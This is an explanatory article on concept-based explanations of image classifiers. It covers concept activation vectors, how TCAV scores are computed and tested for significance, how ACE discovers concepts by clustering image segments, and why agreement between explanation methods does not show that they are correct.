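# Concept-based explanations built on concept activation vectors, and whether they agree

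## What a concept direction is and what it means for two explanations to agree

A concept-based explanation accounts for a trained neural network's output in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can name or recognise. A concept may be a texture, a part of an object, or something less visible, such as a patient's age. If a classifier labels an image "zebra", a concept-based explanation might relate that label to stripes, whereas other kinds of explanation give a weight to each pixel.

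Many of these explanations use a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction inside the network that represents a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CAV, and researchers have since built a family of methods on it. The methods differ in how they find the direction and what they calculate from it, so two of them can rank different concepts highest for the same network. Determining whether the methods are right when they agree is harder than measuring how often they agree.

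### A network cut in two

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into the next, and it can be split into two parts at any layer. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole classifier as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g is the part from the input to the chosen layer and h is the rest. The numbers in g(x) are the activations of the input x. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image network, has 100,352 of them. h turns the activations into one raw score per class, called the logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities.

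In a layer with only two activations, each image can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. Suppose three striped images land at (4, 3), (5, 4) and (3, 5), and three random images at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 0). These six images are the probe set. The line where the coordinates add up to 5 separates the two groups. The CAV for stripes is the arrow perpendicular to that line, pointing to the striped side. Scaled to length one, it is (0.71, 0.71). In a real layer, the line becomes a flat boundary in thousands of dimensions, but the construction is the same.

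A rule that draws such a boundary is a linear classifier. It uses a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product of an image's activations with the CAV measures how far the image lies in the striped direction, and the classifier compares the result with a threshold, here about 3.5. An image at (2, 2) scores about 2.8, so it falls on the random side. Kim and colleagues train a classifier to find the boundary. Schmalwasser and colleagues take the arrow from the average of all the examples to the average of the concept examples, which requires no training. The two methods give the same arrow on these six points but may differ in real layers. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that they coincide under strong assumptions about how the activations are spread out.

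So far the arrow describes only what the layer contains. Learning whether the zebra logit responds to stripes requires the gradient, which lists the rates at which an output changes as each of its inputs changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the simplest case, in which the gradient of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). In a deep network the gradient usually differs from image to image. If the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the two activations is (2, −1) for one image, its dot product with the CAV is 0.71 × 2 − 0.71 × 1 = 0.71, so a small step of 0.1 along the arrow raises the logit by about 0.07. This rate of 0.71 is the logit's sensitivity to the concept. TCAV, the method Kim and colleagues built on this sensitivity, reports the share of a class's inputs for which it is positive.

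The CAV thus enters two different dot products, which are easy to confuse. Its dot product with a layer's activations measures how striped an image is, as represented in that layer. Its dot product with the gradient of a logit shows whether more stripes would raise that logit. A layer can separate striped from random images perfectly even when the gradient of the "truck" logit is perpendicular to the CAV. The layer then contains information about stripes that the truck score doesn't use. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the detection of a concept and its contribution to a prediction as separate problems.

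### Pixels and concepts, single pictures and whole classes

The more familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap (or saliency map), which colours each pixel by its importance to the prediction, often using the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels. Kim and colleagues give the example of heatmaps for two cat pictures, one with brighter ears than the other. Neither map identifies the ears as ears, so a person who wants to know how much ears matter to the label "cat" has to look at picture after picture and guess. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) notes that heatmaps show where a model attends, but not what it recognises there. On a zebra's flank, for example, the stripes, colours and texture all occupy the same pixels. A concept explanation can tell them apart, or at least name one of them. *FACE* (2025) gives the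 example of an animal classifier that relies on "fur" or "ears".

The drawback of using concepts instead of pixels is that someone has to choose the concepts, while the pixels are all given in the input. Kumar and Ahuja warn that a fixed list of concepts may leave out part of what the network computes.

Explanations also differ in scope. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, define a local explanation as one that accounts for the prediction on a single input by the model's behaviour near that input. A global explanation describes trends across a class or a whole dataset. A heatmap is local, while a TCAV score is global. A local and a global explanation can disagree without either being wrong. For example, stripes may raise the zebra logit on nine pictures and lower it on the tenth. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark that compares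 explanations of language models with causal effects, evaluates TCAV only in its global tests for this reason.

### Direction, importance, location

A method's name usually covers several steps, one of which is obtaining the direction. The direction may come from a probe set that a person has assembled, or from concept discovery, in which an algorithm groups or factorises the activations and people work out afterwards what each direction stands for.

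A formula then turns the direction into a concept importance score. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the main formulas have counterparts among methods for scoring pixels and other input features. TCAV corresponds to the plain gradient, and ConceptSHAP to Shapley values, a rule from game theory that credits each player with its average contribution across all possible teams. The concept scores are therefore likely to differ from each other in the same ways as these older methods.

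Some methods also show where the concept appears in the input. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a layer whose activations still have a spatial layout, with one small grid per channel. To make a concept map, it multiplies each grid by the matching entry of the CAV, adds up the results and enlarges the sum to the size of the image.

Two methods may give different explanations because they score the same concept direction differently, or because they apply the same scoring formula to different directions. Comparing the finished explanations is not enough to identify the cause. An experimenter has to hold either the direction or the formula fixed while varying the other.

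### Five things to compare

Agreement between explanations can mean any of the following.

- Reruns of one method give the same answer. The network, the concept and the formula stay as they were, and only the chance elements change, such as the draw of random images in the probe set. Schmalwasser and colleagues averaged their results over 30 such draws, and kept the robustness of each recipe apart from the similarity between recipes.
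- Two methods rank the same list of concepts in the same order. This requires a shared vocabulary, so it suits methods that start from named concepts.
- Two discovery methods find the same set of concepts. Discovered directions come without names, so somebody must first decide which ones correspond, by the angle between the arrows or by the image regions that activate them, and that decision affects the result.
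- Two concept maps pick out the same part of the image. One can also check a map against a region that a person has outlined.
- An explanation matches a measured effect on the model. The experimenter changes the concept in the input, leaves the rest alone as far as possible, and records how the output moves.

Only the measured effect brings in the network's behaviour from outside the explanation. The other comparisons set one explanation beside another.

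### Overlap and rank correlation

The usual measures of agreement come from research on explanations that score pixels and other input features. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into explanations of the same prediction that disagreed, and turned the interviewees' notions of disagreement into formulas. Top-k overlap is the number of items that are among the k most important in both explanations, divided by k. Rank correlation compares the whole order and runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. *Hide and Seek* (2026), for example, uses Spearman's version to compare concept scores with a ranking known in advance.

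Here are two invented rankings of five concepts for the class zebra.

| Concept | Rank by method A | Rank by method B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Mane | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hooves | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Grass | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sky | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Whether these two methods appear to agree depends on the measure. Their top three concepts are the same, so top-3 overlap is 1, the maximum, but top-1 overlap is 0. Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences and n is the number of items. Here that is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. Kendall's tau, another common coefficient, is based on pairs of concepts. The two methods order seven of the ten pairs the same way and three the opposite way, so tau is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4.

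Short lists can also score high on agreement by chance. If method B had ranked the five concepts at random, the Spearman coefficient would still have been 0.6 or more in 21 of the 120 possible orders, about one time in six, and the average top-3 overlap would have been 0.6. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting disease in poultry from sound, makes the related criticism that combining explanations by their similarity does not test whether the consensus exceeds chance.

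Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six attribution methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. On image pixels, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient-based methods, was 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions of the image, had a correlation of 0.90, though the two pairs differ in both the method and the unit scored. Of 14 practitioners who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and 36 per cent described no way of resolving them.

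### Why agreement is not correctness

Agreement between methods is not enough reason to trust what they agree on. In language processing, researchers had been judging new explanations by their correlation with established ones. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) objected in *Order in the Court* that nobody had shown the established ones to be right. Without a known answer, a rank correlation measures only how similar two rankings are.

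Heatmap methods can agree because they share a mistake. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) studied eight methods that pass a relevance score backwards through the network by modified rules. For seven of them, the heatmap hardly depended on the parameters of the later layers, which determine the class. Several of the rules multiply one non-negative matrix per layer, and a long product of such matrices pushes every vector towards a single direction. The last layers then affect mainly the heatmap's overall scale, which normalisation removes. With one of the rules, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical. Similar heatmaps from two of these seven methods would therefore not have been evidence that either method explained the prediction.

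Concept methods may have even more in common, because several scores can be computed from the same concept direction. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes an example from Goyal and colleagues in which vertical bars are red and horizontal bars are green. A network can learn to classify by orientation alone, yet colour receives a high TCAV score. If the red examples in the probe set come from the same data, they are all vertical too, and the direction that separates them from the rest points towards "vertical" as much as towards "red". Another score computed from that direction may well repeat the error. A CAV can also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of non-concept inputs, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues show in *Concept activation vectors* (2025).

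Agreement between explanations is stronger evidence that they are correct when the methods' sources of error are more independent. Getting similar results from repeated runs of one method rules out much of the noise but no systematic errors. Agreement between two methods with separate probe sets and different formulas is better evidence, but both methods still depend on the same network and perhaps on the same confounded data.

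Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many conflicts between feature methods to differences in what the methods calculate, and the same reasoning applies to concept methods. TCAV uses only the sign of the sensitivity, whereas the concept attribution in *Visual-TCAV* (2024) also uses the gradient's size. A concept that slightly raises the logit on every zebra picture would get the highest possible TCAV score and an attribution close to zero, and both numbers would be accurate.

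Even when faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model responds to, is tested directly, the result depends on the choice of test. Suppose a classifier labels an image "zebra" if it detects either stripes or a mane, and an image has both. An explanation that names only stripes passes a test that keeps the stripes and removes everything else, because the label stays the same. It fails a test that removes the stripes and keeps the rest, because the mane is enough to preserve the label. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that for explanations over input features, these two criteria and a third based on predicted changes in the score can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Kumar and Ahuja found that each new method for discovering concepts had come with its own measure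 of faithfulness. They tested some of the earlier measures by replacing the discovered concepts with random ones, which should have lowered the scores, and those measures failed the test.

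## Testing how much stripes matter to the class zebra (TCAV)

Kim and colleagues wanted TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) to be a method that people with little machine learning expertise could apply to a trained network without retraining it. The user supplies example pictures of a concept, and the method returns one number, the TCAV score, for each pair of concept and class. Many later concept methods reuse TCAV's concept direction or its score, along with any faults in them.

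### From example pictures to a score

The user starts by collecting pictures of the concept, such as striped fabrics and fences. The pictures don't have to come from the network's training data, and the network doesn't need a label for stripes. Kim and colleagues found some of their pictures with a search engine. They tested GoogLeNet, an image network, with only 30 pictures per concept and found that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This fits an earlier observation that pictures generated from such a network showed dumbbells with an arm attached.

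The other half of the probe set usually consists of random pictures. A user can instead choose pictures of related concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures, which produces what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV. Many of their published scores come from relative CAVs. Such a score indicates whether a class depends on stripes as opposed to dots and meshes, so it can differ from a score based on random pictures.

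The user then picks a layer and trains a linear classifier on that layer's activations for both sets. This gives the CAV, which is scaled to length one and written v below.

Only now do the zebras come in. For each zebra picture x, the sensitivity to stripes is

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h_k(g(x) + εv) − h_k(g(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(g(x)) · v

As before, g(x) stands for the activations of x, and h_k is the rest of the network, up to the logit of class k (here, zebra). The middle expression takes a tiny step along the CAV, and the dot product on the right gives the same number without the step. The TCAV score is then a simple share:

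TCAV score = (number of pictures of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of pictures of class k)

In the Cambridge master's thesis *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Martin (2019) computed the score both ways for 150 zebra pictures. The thesis used Inception v3, another image network, and the zebra probability instead of the logit. The results matched. The sensitivity to stripes was positive for 146 of the 150 pictures, a score of about 0.97.

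Here is a smaller example with five zebra pictures and invented sensitivities to two concepts.

| Zebra picture | Sensitivity to stripes | Sensitivity to grass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.018 |
| TCAV score | 4/5 = 0.8 | 5/5 = 1 |

Grass gets the higher score, although the zebra logit is on average about fifty times more sensitive to stripes. Without the fourth picture, both concepts would score 1 and look equally important.

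### What the sign leaves out

Kim and colleagues counted signs because a share between 0 and 1 is easy to interpret for a whole class, though they noted that a measure could also account for the size of the sensitivities. Another reason to count signs is that the TCAV score doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. If you multiply all the activations in a layer by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten, the predictions and the TCAV score stay the same, but every sensitivity becomes ten times smaller. This makes raw sensitivities hard to compare between layers or networks.

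Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for a software library, shows this loss of information in real output. It tests stripes on 50 zebra pictures at three layers of GoogLeNet, with two different sets of random pictures. It reports the TCAV score, which is the share of sensitivities that are positive, next to a figure for their size. The score is 0.98 or 1 in all six cases, while the size ranges from 1.08 to 2.20. Both extremes come from the same layer, where the score is exactly 1 with either random set, so the score doesn't reflect the twofold difference in size.

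Some researchers have therefore dropped the count. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark that measures how much concepts change a language model's output, uses the raw sensitivity instead. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) still averages votes but counts a sensitivity near zero as about half a vote, partly because tiny changes in the CAV can otherwise flip the sign. The recommended version first divides each sensitivity by the noise in its estimate. The result reflects how certain the sign is, so a weak effect with very little noise would still score close to 1.

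Keeping the size of each sensitivity doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) trained a network on microscope images of lymph nodes after raising the contrast of the cancerous tissue, so the network could use contrast as a clue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3 per cent and measured how much the prediction changed. When they ranked the images by TCAV's sensitivity to contrast, only 45 per cent of pairs were in the right order, slightly worse than guessing. Their own variant, which takes a step of fixed length along the CAV and recomputes the output, ordered 92 per cent of pairs correctly. On pictures of clothes with altered textures, the gap was smaller, with 53 per cent correct for TCAV and 64 per cent for their variant. A gradient describes only an infinitely small step, and Pfau and colleagues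 concluded that this approximation failed even for the small changes they made. TCAV itself reports only the share of images in a class with positive sensitivity, so errors on single images may partly cancel out.

### The test against chance

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with the same concept pictures but a fresh set of random pictures each time, and get a TCAV score from each run. They apply a two-sided t-test, which compares the distance between the average score and 0.5 with the scatter of the scores. If the distance is too large to attribute to chance, they call the concept significant for the class. They also use a stricter threshold because they test more than one hypothesis.

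The value 0.5 follows from a symmetry. Swapping the two sets of pictures reverses the arrow, which turns a score of 0.98 into 0.02 (provided no sensitivity is exactly zero). If both sets are random, either could equally be called the "concept", so the scores average 0.5 over many draws. A more direct method, which Captum uses, is to train some CAVs on stripes against random pictures and others on random against random, then run the t-test between the two groups of scores. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) also describes the test as a comparison with random vectors.

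The test removes findings that depend on which random pictures happened to be chosen. At one layer of GoogLeNet, for example, some CAVs for "dotted" gave high scores for zebra. Kim and colleagues report that the test eliminated these CAVs, and that stripes always ranked as the most important concept among those that passed.

The significance test doesn't catch confounded concept pictures, such as the red bars that were all vertical. All 500 runs use the same pictures, so the confound skews every arrow in the same way. A significant score also doesn't necessarily mean that the concept matters much to the class. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2, an average score of 0.53 is more than three standard errors from 0.5 and passes the test easily.

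The t-test may even fail to screen out irrelevant concepts. Pfau and colleagues used it to test textures with the class "great white shark" and colours with the class "apron", pairings with no obvious connection, and every concept passed as significant. They attribute this to the scores of noise vectors, which don't follow the normal distribution and vary more than the t-test allows for. They replaced it with a permutation test. They shuffle the labels of the probe pictures 500 times, train a noise vector on each shuffle, and count how often its score lies at least as far from neutral as the real concept's score. With this test, the colours passed in 5 per cent of cases and the textures in 13 per cent, and none passed after a correction for multiple tests.

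That is a serious objection to the original test. However, Pfau and colleagues picked the unrelated pairings by intuition, and a network might well use colour to recognise aprons. The zero also doesn't measure how many real effects the stricter test would miss.

### Encoded or used

Schnoor and colleagues use the classifier's accuracy to judge whether a layer encodes a concept, and the sensitivity to judge whether the network uses the concept for the prediction.

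The classifier's accuracy has to be measured on pictures it didn't see in training. Martin trained on 34 of 50 concept pictures, in layers with at least 80,000 activations. With so few points in so many dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the training pictures, whatever they show. When Martin trained classifiers to tell one set of random pictures from another, they learned nothing that carried over to new pictures.

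With real concepts, the classifier's accuracy depends on the layer. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours did well throughout the network, while those for objects improved in later layers. Martin found a similar rise for scenes such as roads. If accuracy is close to chance, the arrow doesn't represent the concept. The formulas still produce a TCAV score from it, so a user who skips the accuracy check may not notice.

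A CAV's high accuracy doesn't show how the network uses the concept. Martin made a CAV from banded textures, which look different from the more organic stripes in the striped set. Sorting zebra pictures by their similarity to this CAV worked very well, so the layer evidently encoded something about bands. But the TCAV score for zebra was 0, which Martin took to mean that bands hardly matter to the class.

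A score of 0 probably doesn't support that reading. It means that none of the pictures had a positive sensitivity. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) points out that a concept with no consistent effect should score about 0.5 on average. A low score indicates a strong tendency against the class. Unless the sensitivities were all exactly zero, moving towards "banded" made "zebra" less likely on at least some pictures and more likely on none.

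"Used" also has a narrow meaning here, because the sensitivity describes what would happen if the activations moved towards the concept, whether or not the picture shows it. Martin pushed the activations of sky pictures along the striped CAV, and the probability of "zebra" rose steadily towards 1. Pushing any picture's activations far enough along the sky CAV led to the class "ear", which few people would have predicted. A long push may take the activations into a region that no real picture reaches, so results like this are hard to interpret.

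### Captions as a known answer

Most of Kim and colleagues' results on ordinary networks fit common sense or an existing suspicion. Red mattered to the class fire engine, Siberian huskies to dogsled, and the concept "female" to apron. These findings are plausible, but nobody knew the right answers independently, so Kim and colleagues built a dataset in which they could measure what the network relied on.

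Kim and colleagues took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. With no noise, the caption always matched the class, so every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At a noise level of 0.3, each correct caption had a 30 per cent chance of being swapped for a random word, such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each on pictures with a different noise level. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both.

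To find out which, they tested the networks on pictures without captions. High accuracy meant a network had relied on the picture, and a drop meant it had needed the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for both concepts. They built the picture CAV from each class's images, and the caption CAV from captioned images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score of the picture concept were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption and sometimes on the picture. As the captions became noisier, accuracy without captions and the picture concept's TCAV score rose together.

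This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers four networks, and the published comparison plots only two of the three classes, without a correlation coefficient between the scores and the accuracy. Accuracy without captions is also only an approximate ground truth for which concept a network uses, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A network that can recognise a cab from either the picture or the word will classify cabs accurately without captions, even if the word still raises the cab logit when present. The experiment therefore tests the picture concept's score better than the caption concept's.

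Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the same information from heatmaps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used the networks trained with no noise and with full noise. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, whose pixel rankings Krishna and colleagues later found to be uncorrelated. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of class and heatmap method. In each task, the worker looked at four pictures with their heatmaps, rated on a ten-point scale how important the picture and the caption each were to the network, and then rated their own confidence.

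The workers identified the more important concept from the heatmaps only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or favoured the wrong one. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Whenever one heatmap method led to the right answer, the other did not. A user who compared the two would have noticed a conflict but had no way to tell which to believe.

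The comparison with TCAV is somewhat uneven, because TCAV received the two concepts in advance and produced a number for each, while the workers had to infer importance from coloured pixels. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people would interpret TCAV scores correctly. Some heatmap methods also do well when a computer does the scoring. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) added a dog to the pictures of more and more classes, which made the dog less useful for telling the classes apart. TCAV followed the measured loss of accuracy from removing the dog more closely than any other method tested, but the heatmap method Grad-CAM came close behind. The Visual-TCAV paper later tested TCAV in a separate experiment where the right answer was known.

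### Doctors' concepts, and concepts nobody suspects

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4. The concepts were signs that doctors look for at each grade, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from laser treatment. At grade 4, the relevant signs had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score.

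At grade 1, the scores partly departed from medical practice. A type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 scored relatively high. The network also often graded mild cases as 2 instead of 1, as one would expect if it gave that sign too much weight. The medical expert whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the sign less importance at grade 1. The departure at grade 1 is arguably better evidence for TCAV than the agreement at grade 4. The pattern of errors comes from the network's own output, whereas a match with doctors' criteria doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because a network can reach the right grade for reasons doctors don't share.

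In both the medical case and the caption experiment, the investigators knew which concepts to test. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Kim, studied what happens when the user doesn't. They trained networks to rely on planted artefacts and evaluated concept activation, heatmaps and rankings of training examples. All three types of explanation were ineffective at exposing an artefact the user didn't know about, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. TCAV can score only the concepts it is given, and a user who doesn't suspect blur won't collect blurred pictures. This is one reason to look for concepts automatically.

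## Finding concepts by clustering image segments (ACE)

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) aimed to make TCAV work without user-supplied concepts, because the list of possible concepts is endless and someone has to collect examples of each one. Their method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), takes a trained classifier and some pictures of one class, cuts the pictures into segments, and groups the segments that have similar activations. Each group then serves as the example set for one concept, which TCAV scores. A person is needed only at the end, to look at each group and decide what it shows. Two of the four authors, Kim and Wexler, had also worked on TCAV.

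### From fifty photographs to a ranked list

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, the network Martin used, with 100 randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took 50 training photographs per class. ACE cuts each photograph into segments three times with SLIC, a fast algorithm that joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It aims for 15, 50 and then 80 segments, because small segments tend to capture textures and large ones parts or whole objects. This makes about 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 per class.

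The network accepts only pictures of a fixed size. ACE therefore fills the area around each segment with a uniform grey, the network's default zero value, and resizes the result without preserving its proportions. It then runs each resized segment through the network up to a late layer called mixed_8. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this layer as a compromise, because earlier layers are better at matching textures and colours and later ones are better at matching objects.

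ACE then treats the distance between two segments' activations as a measure of how alike they look. It groups the segments with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres (here 25), assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. From each cluster, ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre and discards the rest as outliers. It also drops whole clusters, unless they meet at least one of these conditions:

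- The segments come from more than half of the photographs.
- The segments come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and there are more than 50 of them.
- There are more than 100 segments.

The counts must refer to the clusters before trimming, since trimmed clusters have at most 40 segments. The aim is to keep something like asphalt, which appears in almost every photograph of a police van, and to drop a patch of grass that appears in only one.

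ACE keeps at most 1,000 of the roughly 7,250 segments. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, object that ACE provides no way to measure how much information is lost at this stage. The rules also tend to discard rare clues. A small sticker in five of the 50 photographs would yield perhaps fifteen segments, too few to be kept as a cluster, even if the sticker determined the prediction in all five.

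Finally, ACE computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster. The instructions for the released code, *ACE* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019), recommend training CAVs against more than 20 different sets of random photographs.

### Do people see a concept in each cluster?

Ghorbani and colleagues set three requirements for a concept rather than defining it exactly. Meaningfulness requires that an example mean something on its own, and that different people associate similar meanings with it. Coherence requires that examples of a concept look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. Importance requires that the concept be necessary for correctly predicting the class.

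A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer found these requirements ill-defined and partly inconsistent. For instance, "car" is a meaningful concept, but cars can look very different from one another. ACE groups segments by visual similarity, so it favours similar appearance over shared meaning when the two conflict.

To test coherence, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people six images at a time and asked which one didn't belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's clusters and fifteen used concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants answered correctly on 99 per cent of the ACE questions and 97 per cent of the hand-labelled ones, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the test can't show which set is more coherent. ACE had also removed the segments farthest from each cluster's centre beforehand, which makes the odd one out easier to spot.

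In a test of meaningfulness, 30 participants chose between four segments from one ACE cluster and four random segments from the same class. They judged the cluster more meaningful 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56 per cent of them used the most common word or a synonym, and 77 per cent used one of the two most common. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

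The naming result is harder to interpret because nobody named the hand-labelled concepts for comparison. When a NeurIPS reviewer asked how similar the answers were, the authors calculated for their reply that two participants gave the same answer to an average of 5.8 of the 15 questions, or 39 per cent. So the clusters clearly weren't random, but two people often named the same cluster differently. If explanations from two discovery methods are compared by concept name, some of the disagreement will come from the people doing the naming.

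Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) used a harder test in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. They showed 41 people a picture with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. With ACE's concepts, people were right 43 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing, and they marked 46 per cent of the concepts as recognisable. The researchers were testing a competing method of their own, which did better, and they used a different network, ResNet50. Still, the gap between 99 and 43 per cent suggests that the original intruder test was easy. A cluster of wheels is easy to tell from an unrelated image but may be hard to tell from four other clusters cut from pictures of the same vehicle.

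### An importance ranking inherited from TCAV

People can judge whether a cluster is coherent but not whether the network depends on it, so ACE uses TCAV to measure that. Ghorbani and colleagues note that another score could be used instead, and they told the reviewers that they chose TCAV because it was simple and suited their goal.

ACE and TCAV can therefore agree on a concept's importance without independently confirming it. Suppose a user's pictures of striped fabrics give stripes a TCAV score of 0.98 for zebra, and ACE finds a cluster of zebra skin that scores 1. Because the two sets of examples come from different places, the match is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on which pictures of stripes were chosen. But both scores are the share of positive sensitivities, which ignores the size of the effect, so their agreement isn't evidence that this share measures importance.

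ACE also takes all its concept examples from the class it is explaining, which introduces a confound that a careful TCAV user could avoid. A direction that separates pieces of zebra photographs from random photographs may point partly towards "zebra photograph" in general, much as the direction for red bars pointed towards "vertical". This could raise the scores of many clusters at once. It can't fully explain the scores, though, since asphalt didn't come out as important for police vans even though it fills their photographs.

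### Adding and removing concepts

The third requirement concerns necessity, but TCAV measures sensitivity. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore tested the ranking with evidence from outside TCAV, by changing images and recording the network's accuracy. They took 1,000 ImageNet validation images from the same 100 classes, segmented them, and assigned each segment to the concept with the most similar examples. They then looked for the smallest set of concepts sufficient for the right prediction, adding concepts from the most important down. They also looked for the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

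The top five concepts were enough to restore accuracy to about 80 per cent of its original level. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the photographs it had classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues also plotted the results for concepts in random and reverse order as baselines.

These curves are based on the number of concepts, but concepts differ in size, and removing one that covers half the picture would lower accuracy whether or not its content mattered. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, therefore plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed, and filled the gaps with an algorithm that extends the surrounding image. They also warn that the steepest possible drop comes from a "concept" that covers the whole object, which would explain no more than an ordinary heatmap. They left out the sufficiency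 test because most of the picture would be missing, and the network would be classifying images very different from those it was trained on.

Grobrügge and colleagues ran a sufficiency test on 500 photographs from ten classes, and ACE performed close to random. This seems to contradict the original result, but the two experiments used different networks, classes and ways of measuring progress, and the later test added only concepts that occurred in at least 75 per cent of the images. Each result may be correct for its own setting, but the original figure of 80 per cent evidently doesn't hold in every setting.

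Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognize a class from its pieces without their usual arrangement. They placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image, 100 times per class. The network classified more than 80 per cent of these collages correctly for 20 classes, including zebra, and over 40 per cent for more than half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1 per cent (the paper prints 0.001). This is strong evidence that the selected pieces carry information the network uses, although the paper reports no comparison with collages of low-ranked pieces from the same photographs.

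### Basketball without the ball

For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then checked 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48. They concluded that the network had picked up a correlation in the data.

Several pieces of evidence support this reading. The TCAV score indicates that moving the activations towards the jersey cluster tends to raise the basketball score. The count shows that jerseys were available as a clue during training. The network also classified collages of jerseys as basketball. However, "jersey" is the authors' interpretation of the cluster, and the segments may also contain skin, numbers or the colours of a court.

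The claim that jerseys matter more than the ball has less support. The TCAV ranking doesn't depend on the size of the response, which could be larger for the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues also don't report how many of the 50 photographs contained a ball. If nearly all did, the correlation would explain why the network uses jerseys but not why they rank above the ball. A direct test would be to paint the jerseys out of some photographs and the ball out of others, then compare the drop in the basketball score.

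They also found it interesting that, for the class "carousel", the lights mattered more than the seats. They don't report a count of the training photographs, so this conclusion depends on the TCAV ranking and their interpretation of the two clusters.

### Objections to the segments

Much of the later criticism concerns how the segments are resized and padded. A car window stretched to fill the frame and surrounded by grey is unlike anything in the training data, so it may produce different activations from the same window in a photograph. Vielhaben and colleagues add that resizing distorts a segment's proportions and discards its scale. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) warn in *CRAFT* that the fill colour can bias the explanation.

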